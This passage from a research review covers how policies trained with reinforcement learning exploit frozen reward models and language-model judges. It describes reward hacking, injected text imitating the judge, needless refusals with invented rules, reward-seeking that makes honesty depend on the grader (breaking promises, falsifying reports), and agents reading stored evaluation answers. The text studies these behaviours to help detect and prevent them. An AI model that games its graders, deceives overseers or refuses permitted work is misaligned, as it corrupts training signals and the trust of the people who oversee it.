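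OpenAI could have made the trade-off visible by keeping a frozen copy of each reward signal and scoring the old and new models' answers to the same stored prompts. If the primary signal really had been restraining sycophancy, its scores would probably have fallen on prompts in which users sought approval, while scores on the thumbs signal rose. The record would have needed enough prompts of that kind to be useful, and an average over all prompts might still have hidden the fall. Someone would also have had to read the answers whose scores had moved in opposite directions to identify the behaviour as sycophancy.

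### What the developer can control

Developers can make a judge almost as constant as a frozen reward model if they have its weights. They can store the weights, the prompt and the server software together, and fix the temperature and the order of the answers. They can also remove the effect of batch size by using code Thinking Machines has published, which adds numbers in the same order for every batch. The judge may then repeat even its written reasoning exactly, if the hardware and software stay the same.

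A developer using a commercial judge can choose a dated version and log every prompt, reply and score. If the developer reaches the model through another product, the log should also include any instructions that product adds. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that worsened answers in its coding products but did not affect the direct interface to the model.

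Regrading a stored set of answers can reveal unannounced changes to a judge, and a small set is often enough. Sunkavalli estimates that regrading 20 essays would have detected four of the five version changes with at least 86% probability. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays. This check compares only average scores, so it could miss a change in how the judge ranks the answers. Zhang and Yang propose a fuller check of about 200 gradings, which tests whether the scores have bunched together, whether the order has changed by more than the judge's usual variation, and whether the average has moved. They set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, but the check also gave plausible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models.

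These checks can detect a change but can't prevent it. The provider still controls the hardware, the batching and the content filters, and in *Who Drifted* (2026) a filter stopped a commercial judge from grading three of about 1,500 answers. The provider also decides how long a version remains available. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study. The model's scores for the Portuguese essays were already logged, but it could no longer grade the English ones.

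## How policies exploit graders that never change

A grader that never changes keeps its flaws, and the policy has the whole training run to find them. Researchers have measured the damage by training policies against fixed graders and checking the results against a gold standard. In these experiments, policies exploited both reward models and judges, though partly in different ways.

### The rise and fall of true quality

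Most of the later experiments copy a set-up from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human ratings, the OpenAI researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It picked the better answer in each of about 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices and optimised policies against each one. The gold model also scored the policies' answers during optimisation.

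The researchers used two optimisation methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights.

They measured how far either method had moved the policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, here the average of log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) over the optimised policy's answers. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives about 5.9. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score R followed these curves:

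best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines how quickly quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at a distance of d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. The gain is gone by d = 4, or about 24 million answers. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance at which quality peaks. The small reward model's score keeps rising throughout.

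Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Noise is one of two proposed explanations for the gap between reward and quality. Suppose a reward is the sum of true quality and random error, both normally distributed, and quality accounts for three-quarters of the variation in reward. Selecting answers with high rewards also selects errors that happen to raise the reward, so each extra point of reward brings only 0.75 points of quality on average. Noise of this kind makes quality rise less than reward, but it can't make quality fall.

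The fall probably happens because the reward model is scoring answers unlike those it was trained on. Longer answers may really have been better among its training examples, but optimisation eventually produces answers far longer than any of those.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point did not improve the quality it could reach at a given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping the run early.

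Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality. The average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting more data raises the limit very slowly. If pM grows from 10,000 to 1 million, the maximum gain rises by about 21%.

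Aouad and colleagues tested this kind of relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The relationship accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-n sampling and directly reweighted the policy's answers, so the test did not include the dynamics of a reinforcement learning run.

Quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons. The formula fitted well when GPT-4's preferences were the measure of quality. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop the decline.

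### The same test with judges

Liu and colleagues applied this design to the smaller judges they had trained to copy gpt-oss-120b, which served as the gold standard. They used these judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

The copies that scored immediately led to severe reward hacking at every size. Larger copies generally let gold ratings peak higher and fall later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the hacking. A KL divergence penalty didn't prevent it either.

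Rubrics didn't stop the policies from exploiting the 14-billion-parameter judge either. The gold standard wrote a separate rubric for each instruction, and the judge used these rubrics both in training and when grading the policies. Its agreement with the gold standard rose from 87.8 to 89.7.

These judges resemble classic reward models, but they use grading instructions and were trained on scores instead of comparisons. They are similar enough to suggest that a classic model would fail in a similar way, as Gao and colleagues' models did, but the experiment can't show which kind a policy would take longer to exploit.

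With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned to imitate the gold standard's reasoning, the policies' gold ratings never fell. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By the logic of Gao and colleagues' experiment, this looks like success. The researchers discovered the problem only by reading the highest-rated policy's answers. These were the needless refusals described earlier, with invented rules and self-praise, and the pattern was consistent across 100 examples.

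The judges' instructions already contained rules against such text, because preliminary runs had produced it. The researchers then rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to target the pattern, but the gold standard still failed to detect it.

The same policy, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was also tested on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind o3 at 92.4%, but only 39.1% on hard prompts.

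Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. The policy misstated the user's request in ways that favoured its own answers. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these made-up requirements as real. Both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b date from 2025, and newer judges may be harder to fool.

A gold standard can miss reward hacking if it shares a weakness with the grader. This also makes it hard to tell how much a judge's reasoning helps. Liu and colleagues varied the average length of a judge's reasoning from 43 to 982 tokens, and longer reasoning produced policies with higher gold ratings. But the highest ratings in the study went to worthless answers, so some of the apparent benefit may come from policies getting better at deceiving the gold standard.

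Raychev and colleagues found the opposite ranking in creative writing, where judges that answered immediately usually trained the better policies. Policies trained by those judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for policies trained by reasoning judges. In each study, the gold standard gave higher ratings to policies whose judges worked the way it did. gpt-oss-120b reasoned before answering, and Raychev and colleagues' gold model did not. The disagreement may therefore come more from the choice of gold standard than from the effect of reasoning.

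Stories in the creative-writing experiment also lost variety despite high gold ratings. In one setting, a policy was trained by an immediate judge, and 94% of the stories from its best-rated stage began with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues' results also suggest that keeping a policy close to its starting point can do more harm than good. When they reduced the strength of this restraint from 0.1 to 0.002, the policy's peak gold rating rose from about 378 to 1,122. The judge in that test answered immediately and the runs were fairly short, so weaker restraint might have done more harm later.

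### Wrong answers that convince a judge

Mathematics provides a better gold standard than another language model, because a program can check the final answer. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. Wang gave a frozen judge each problem and solution, but not the correct answer, and asked whether the solution was right. The reward came from the judge's probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

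The smaller policy trained for 150 steps against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. On held-out problems, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while its accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. The table shows results for the same policy under seven judges.

| Judge | Share accepted at the start | Share accepted at step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
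| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

Within a family, larger judges did less damage, but size predicted damage poorly across families. The better a judge separated right from wrong answers before training, the less the policy learned to fool it, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy.

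To test whether the judges caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with rewards for correct final answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 0.054 in accuracy, with a 95% interval of 0.013 to 0.096. The smaller policy gained 0.022, which was not distinguishable from zero. The judges therefore explain why the larger policy didn't improve, but the smaller one may have had little to gain from such a short run. The short run doesn't explain the falls in the table, because the smaller policy's accuracy barely moved when it was trained on correct answers.

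The accepted mistakes often looked like good work. In one solution, the larger policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that mistakes like these can also fool judges not used in training. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model judged its own answers to the same kind of problem and learned from those verdicts. It had to answer without writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

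Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. Gemma 3 12B accepted 76% of the model's wrong answers before the model was trained and 92% afterwards. The rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen judge. It rose from 44% to 55% even for a panel that accepted an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it. Combining judges helps little if they accept the same wrong answers. Panels can also preserve the opposite error. Yue and Vance found that when the members of a jury all tended to reject correct answers, the trained policy learned to refuse the questions.

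A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the policy's true accuracy only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so the gap cannot be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou measured a gap of 0.74 when accuracy was 0.20, which put the limit at about 0.80. When the model could write out its reasoning and started with an accuracy of 0.84, the gap was 0.09.

Changing how the judge worked was far more effective than adding judges. A judge told to solve the problem and compare results still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, it accepted about 1%. A judge that works independently and accepts only an exact match can be fooled only when it makes the same mistake as the policy. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, therefore can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% on these problems. When Zhou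 used this method to supply the rewards, the false-positive rate stayed at zero.

The method gives less protection on problems that the judge often gets wrong, and it doesn't apply to tasks without a single correct answer. A classic reward model can't use the method, because it produces a score without writing an answer.

### Judges of retrieval systems

The same weakness affects retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents before answering. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared six systems on questions about perovskite solar cells. With reference answers, the judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus, ranked all six in the correct order. Without them, its ranking was less accurate, and smaller open-weight judges reversed the order, favouring systems that answered from memory over systems that looked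 up the evidence.

A grader can estimate a system's average accuracy well and still make many individual errors that a policy could exploit. Claude Opus, with only the retrieved passages to check against, estimated that one system was right 52.2% of the time, and the true figure was 52.6%. The estimate was close because the judge accepted 26.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 24.2% of the right ones, and these errors cancelled out. If a developer used this judge for rewards, training would favour the kinds of wrong answer it accepts, and the errors would no longer cancel out.

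Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, deliberately exploited a fixed judge that graded answers by checking for "nuggets", the short facts that a good answer should contain. They modified their own retrieval system, Crucible, to tailor its answers to the judge. It achieved near-perfect scores when it had or could predict the nuggets or the wording of the judge's prompt. They recommend keeping these details hidden from the people who build the systems being judged.

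Keeping a judge's prompt secret is harder during training. The policy normally can't read the prompt, but it can infer much of its content from thousands of rewards based on the same criteria. Freezing the prompt makes an audit meaningful, but it also gives the policy more time to learn those criteria.

### What each grader responds to

A reward model and a judge both read the policy's text, but the text can affect them differently. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists known faults of each, such as length bias in reward models and order sensitivity in judges, and adds that judges are overconfident and vulnerable to deliberate attack.

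The attacks work because a judge receives its instructions and the policy's answer as one stretch of text. An answer can include a passage that seems to come from the user, the developer or the judge itself, and the judge may treat it as genuine. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote such passages without being told to.

An ordinary reward model has no instructions for an answer to override. It can still give self-praise a high score if such text resembles the answers that annotators preferred, and the highest-scoring long answers that Christian, Kirk and colleagues found did include praise. An attack on a reward model therefore tends to exploit learned associations, whereas an attack on a judge can also override the judge's instructions.

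Judges respond to surface features too. Wahi used an automatic optimiser to improve the prompt of a system whose explanations a judge was grading. The judge gave weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser produced a prompt that made the system open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The scores rose, although the passage added no information. Length has a less consistent effect. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge after training were shorter on average than those that had fooled it before.

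Some exploits bypass the grader's judgement. In Wahi's early tests, the agents had access to a file system that contained the results of previous evaluations, and some read the answers there. Freezing a reward model or a judge does not prevent this.

A developer choosing between the two kinds of grader has to weigh these extra risks of a judge against its extra defences. A judge can work out its own answer before it grades, and it can consider objections to the answer it is grading. Lyu and colleagues found that the weakness a policy discovers first depends partly on the answers it already tends to produce. A weakness to planted instructions therefore does no harm until the policy happens to write something like them.

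### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a critic's objections can protect a frozen judge from reward hacking. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on difficult mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The researchers had the correct answers but used them for training in only one comparison run.

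In the ordinary set-up, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate set-up, the policy also played a critic that argued against the solution, and the judge read both before voting. If the solution received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. Training updated the policy on the rewards from both roles and kept the judge's weights fixed.

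Without a critic, the rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments that looked as if the judge had written them. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Averaging eight votes did not prevent this.

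With a critic, the policy did not develop these tricks, and its accuracy stayed near the peak for much longer. The judge's Matthews correlation coefficient fell steadily in the ordinary set-up but remained stable under debate. This coefficient measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
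|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards for correct final answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and training on correct answers. The 2.1-point gain is modest, and staying near the peak may matter more in practice, because a developer without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop the ordinary run.

The critic worked under a word limit. In early experiments without one, it wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. The researchers then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding them, which kept the two roles in balance. At 150 words the critic used more emphatic language and sometimes dominated the judge again, though accuracy held steady. The limits also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors fully.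 Kenton and colleagues think that debate will normally lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

Other changes to the set-up failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions made the hacking start sooner, and requiring solutions in numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. A critic that did not learn during training was no better than having no critic. This suggests that the critic has to keep learning as the policy finds new ways to exploit the judge, even if the judge doesn't change.

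The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it sooner, and debate offered less protection. Letting the policy reply to the critic restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the critic invented quotations from the solution and the policy responded with capital letters and accusations.

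It is less clear whether exploitation depends on the judge's own quality or on how much weaker it is than the policy. Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker, but weakening a judge changes both. Wang tried to separate them using judges that were mostly stronger than the policy. In one planned comparison, the less accurate judge was exploited 3.5 times sooner, even though it had a larger lead over its policy. This favours the judge's own quality as the explanation, but 12 pairings were too few to settle the question.

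Debate also has drawbacks. Only half of each training batch improved the solutions, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. They tested debate only on mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite error. On questions of taste or value, it may be harder for the judge to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive.

### Policies that reason about their grader

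Gao and colleagues also described a policy actively manipulating its grader, a form of exploitation they did not expect their experiments to capture. They considered 2022 models too weak to do this, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since studied a related behaviour they call reward-seeking, in which a model predicts what its grader rewards and adjusts its behaviour to match. The grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluation or a monitor. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking. A model can hack rewards out of habit, for example by skipping difficult software tests, without predicting what a grader rewards. A reward-seeking model can also behave well, as long as it predicts that good behaviour will be rewarded.

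*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from late in training. A user asked the model for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray note describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Such reasoning is not a reliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs and measured the effect on its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of Python code while OpenAI's leadership prefers the alternative. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure is

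grader gap = (rate of the style when the grader favours it) − (rate of the style when the grader opposes it)

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Because the two authorities always disagree, the gap shows which one the model follows. A model that used the grader's preference as evidence of what the leadership wanted would have no reason to follow the grader here.

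The researchers applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. When they set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gaps stayed small.

In a test of the method, a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards had an average grader gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second, milder reward hacker.

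Honesty also came to depend on the model's beliefs about its grader. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Early in the o3 run, changing the model's belief about what the grader rewarded had little effect on whether it kept its promise, but the effect was large late in the run. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave the same result.

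These findings come from a single run without safety training, and the researchers supplied the beliefs. Anthropic has reported related signs in its own models. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal states detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This shows that the model took account of a grader, but not that it changed its behaviour to please one.

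Testing a frozen grader cannot reveal whether a policy is reward-seeking, because the grader may score every answer correctly. An honest policy would then earn the same scores as a policy that is honest only when it expects a reward for honesty. The two could behave differently once the second policy believes that no one is grading it, or that the grader rewards something else.

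## Whether testing before training predicts the exploits

Before training, a developer can submit bad answers to a grader and list the ones it accepts. But a policy learns only from answers it writes itself, and it may never write most of the answers on the list. This matters because the case for frozen reward models assumes that such testing finds the flaws training would exploit.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

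Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied verifiers, which are graders that compare a policy's answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one. Rule-based verifiers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of right ones, usually because of an unexpected format. The researchers had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. They tried both DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as published and a copy that they had fine-tuned to verify answers. Fine-tuning raised the share of right answers that the model recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of the answers it accepted that were right from 68% to 73%.

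The less accurate original worked better in training. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with it averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for rules alone. With the fine-tuned copy, the reward surged after about 450 iterations, and GPT-4o's ratings of the same policy later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long run of gibberish.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on both models. The original accepted empty symbols less often than the copy (23.6% against 29.5%) but gibberish more often (20.8% against 10.6%). A developer could not have predicted from these figures that the policy would exploit only the copy. The researchers suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy did exploit the copy.

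One reason is that an average over one kind of answer hides large differences between individual strings. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same two models on "{" alone, the original accepted it on 13% of problems and the copy on 63%.

The xVerify family of verifiers resisted nearly every attack. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted about 1% or less of each main kind of worthless answer, and a policy trained with it showed no sign of exploiting it. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that xVerify gives a verdict without written reasoning, which leaves an attacker less text to manipulate. Omitting the reasoning is not enough by itself, since Liu and colleagues' policies severely exploited judges that only output a score. Unlike those judges, xVerify was given the correct answer.

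### Measuring exposure

To predict which flaw a policy will learn, Lyu and colleagues combine a measurement of the judge with a measurement of the policy:

exposure = answers per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the starting policy writes a given kind of bad answer, and the false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying the two by the number of answers per step gives exposure, the expected number of times the flaw is rewarded in each step at the start of training. If the policy writes 256 answers per step, a flaw with a propensity of 4% and a false-positive rate of 0.6 is rewarded 256 × 0.04 × 0.6 ≈ 6.1 times per step. A flaw with a propensity of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.9 is rewarded about 2.3 times. The first flaw is rewarded almost three times as often, although testing only the judge would make the second look worse.

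The experiment had four stages:

1. The researchers chose 14 patterns of worthless answer, including "{", "Thought process:", a bare claim to be correct and a fake system notice. They submitted an example of each to every judge on 471 problems.
2. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with these examples. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the data, and the amounts rotated across three versions of the policy. How common a pattern was therefore did not depend on how often the judges accepted it.
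3. They sampled 4,000 answers from each version on each set of prompts to measure propensity, and recorded every exposure before training.
4. They trained with GRPO for 300 steps, using only the judge's verdicts as rewards. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong, accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

The planting was necessary because only 19 of the original policy's 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns.

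Of the 36 main runs, 24 were split among four judges, nine among three other judges, and three were controls without planted answers. In the 12 runs where the policy exploited the judge, the first pattern exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. In five of those runs, that pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

The table also gives the AUROC for the 24 runs with the first four judges. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing would give 0.5.

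| Basis for the prediction | AUROC | First exploit correct, out of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 | 6 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 | 2 |
| Low accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | Cannot rank patterns |

False-positive rate has nearly as high an AUROC as exposure, probably because both measures give low ranks to the many patterns that judges almost never accept. The two measures disagree about the most dangerous patterns, which a developer most needs to rank correctly. A judge's low accuracy predicted exploits worse than guessing would, but four judges are too few to conclude that accurate judges are riskier.

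The researchers also ran a more direct test with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. They chose pairs in which one pattern had the higher propensity and the other the higher false-positive rate. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six runs. False-positive rate alone predicted the wrong one in four runs, and propensity alone did so in the other two.

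Exposure also gives a rough idea of timing. In the main runs, the step t at which exploitation began was related to exposure x by

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

For the two flaws in the example, this gives about step 43 and step 119. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation began within the range the researchers had recorded in advance, but earlier than the central estimate.

### Why hard prompts matter

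The policy exploited a judge in 12 runs, all on hard prompts, which it had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before training. It exploited no judge on easy prompts, which it had solved five to seven times. This is partly because of how GRPO compares answers within a group.

Suppose the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, giving 1 to those and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is q, and the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

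(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted answer has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one the judge accepts, and 0.35 if the judge accepts seven. On a hard prompt, the worthless answer may be the only one that earns a reward, so the update reinforces it strongly. The update reinforces it less on an easy prompt, where correct answers also earn rewards.

An exploit also has to earn more than the policy's other answers do on average. For a flaw with false-positive rate f, the average advantage is approximately

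(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21% of answers to hard prompts and about 64% of answers to easy ones. A flaw with a false-positive rate of 0.6 would therefore have an average advantage of about 0.96 on hard prompts, where training would reinforce it, and −0.08 on easy ones, where training would slightly discourage it. This helps explain why patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did no harm on easy prompts. Multiplying this average advantage by propensity gave an AUROC of 0.993, even higher than that of exposure.

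The two sets of prompts also came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. The judges accepted the worthless answers equally often on both sets, so the difference did not arise because they were more lenient on hard prompts.

### Blocking a flaw and later exploits

A developer might respond to an audit by blocking the worst flaw. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern first as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, and the policy then exploited something else.

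The exposure predictions were right in three of these four runs, and predictions from false-positive rate alone were right in none. In the run where exposure failed, the predicted exploit was the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge accepted 26% of all the policy's early answers, so writing the notice gave the policy almost no advantage.

Exposure does not predict what happens after the first exploit. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the other pattern had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.89 to 1.46. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was the first exploit. Once most of the policy's answers follow a pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time, the average reward is about 0.6, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. The false-positive rate therefore matters more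 as training continues. Before a long run, a developer would have to fix every frequently accepted pattern that the policy might still write, not just the one with the highest exposure.

### What the test needs

All seven graders in this experiment were frozen judges, and some wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The method worked because each judge stayed the same from the audit to the end of training and the researchers had the exact policy that training would start from. It did not need a reward model that outputs a single number.

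With a small change, the method should also work for a reward model. A reward model scores answers instead of accepting or rejecting them, so the developer would measure how far a pattern's average score is above the policy's usual score and multiply the difference by propensity. Lyu and colleagues did not test this.

Results for one policy may not hold for another, even with the same judge. Huang and colleagues' policy did not exploit the original DeepSeek model, but when Lyu and colleagues used that model as one of their judges, one of their three policy versions exploited it on hard prompts. That version was the only one for which any pattern's exposure exceeded 1.92. All three versions exploited the fine-tuned copy.

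The main limitation is that the researchers planted the flaws. In the three control runs, the policy exploited nothing. The experiment therefore shows which flaw prevails once the policy writes several, but not how a policy starts to write one. It also used only one small policy, and only problems with whole-number answers.

A rare flaw may not appear in the sample at all. If none of 4,000 answers contains it, its propensity is probably below 0.00075, so its exposure is probably at most 0.19. At that rate, it would be rewarded about 58 times in 300 steps and about 580 times in 3,000. Each exploited pattern had been rewarded at least 234 times before exploitation began, so a long run could lead to exploitation of a flaw that was absent from the sample, if the same relationship holds over that many steps.

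The research group EleutherAI tried to measure propensities that are too small for ordinary sampling. It fine-tuned a copy of a model on programming exploits, then used the opening words of the copy's reasoning to steer the model towards an exploit. The estimate corrects for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself:

estimated propensity = average of [1 if the answer is an exploit, otherwise 0] × P(opening under the model) / P(opening under the copy)

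Early in training, these estimates were 100 to 100,000 times too low. The openings were about exploiting the test, but most of the model's early exploits came from ordinary reasoning that happened to produce exploitative code. The trend in the estimates, however, perfectly separated the exploits that became common from those that did not. This was an easy test, because it mostly compared a model fine-tuned on exploits with models fine-tuned on other data, and it did not involve reinforcement learning.

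Some flaws also have no fixed string to test. Wang's policies fooled judges with fluent solutions that contained an ordinary mistake. Wang screened eight measures of the judge on eight pairings of judge and policy, looking for one that would predict the resulting damage. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with that damage, compared with 0.76 for a simpler measure, the judge's ability to separate right from wrong answers. Wang then fixed the prediction in advance and tested it on three new judges. The result was inconclusive and did not favour the new measure over the simpler one.

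### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Exposure compares flaws within a single run, where everything else about training is the same. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) compared different training set-ups, using small models trained on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one environment, a model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. They recorded 325 runs and noted the first step at which at least half of the answers were exploits.

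The starting propensity did not determine when a policy reached the halfway point. A policy that exploited the loophole more often at the start could take longer to get there than one that rarely did. The order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt all affected the timing. More answers per prompt could make exploitation happen earlier, probably because the policy was more likely to stumble on the loophole. Starting with easy prompts also made it happen earlier, perhaps because this left until the end the hard prompts, which had few correct answers to compete with the exploit. That fits Lyu and colleagues' results.

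To predict the step, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that stores, for each prompt, the probabilities that the policy's answer is correct, an exploit, or neither. The simulator draws imaginary answers from these probabilities, updates the probabilities by a rule learned from real runs, and repeats. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the step in eight new set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median step for a set-up differed from the median in real runs by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of the same set-up. They also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, which delayed exploitation by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary ones.

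To use this method, the developer needs a test of the grader, real runs on the same prompts, and a reliable way to detect the exploit. The last two are not available for a flaw that nobody knows about.

### Searching for unknown flaws

Automated red-teaming can find more flaws. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) generates awkward answers and compares a rule-based verifier's decisions on them with those of a stricter version. Ray found that math-verify, an existing mathematics verifier, accepted some partial answers. The method requires a stricter verifier, which is hard to write for open-ended tasks.

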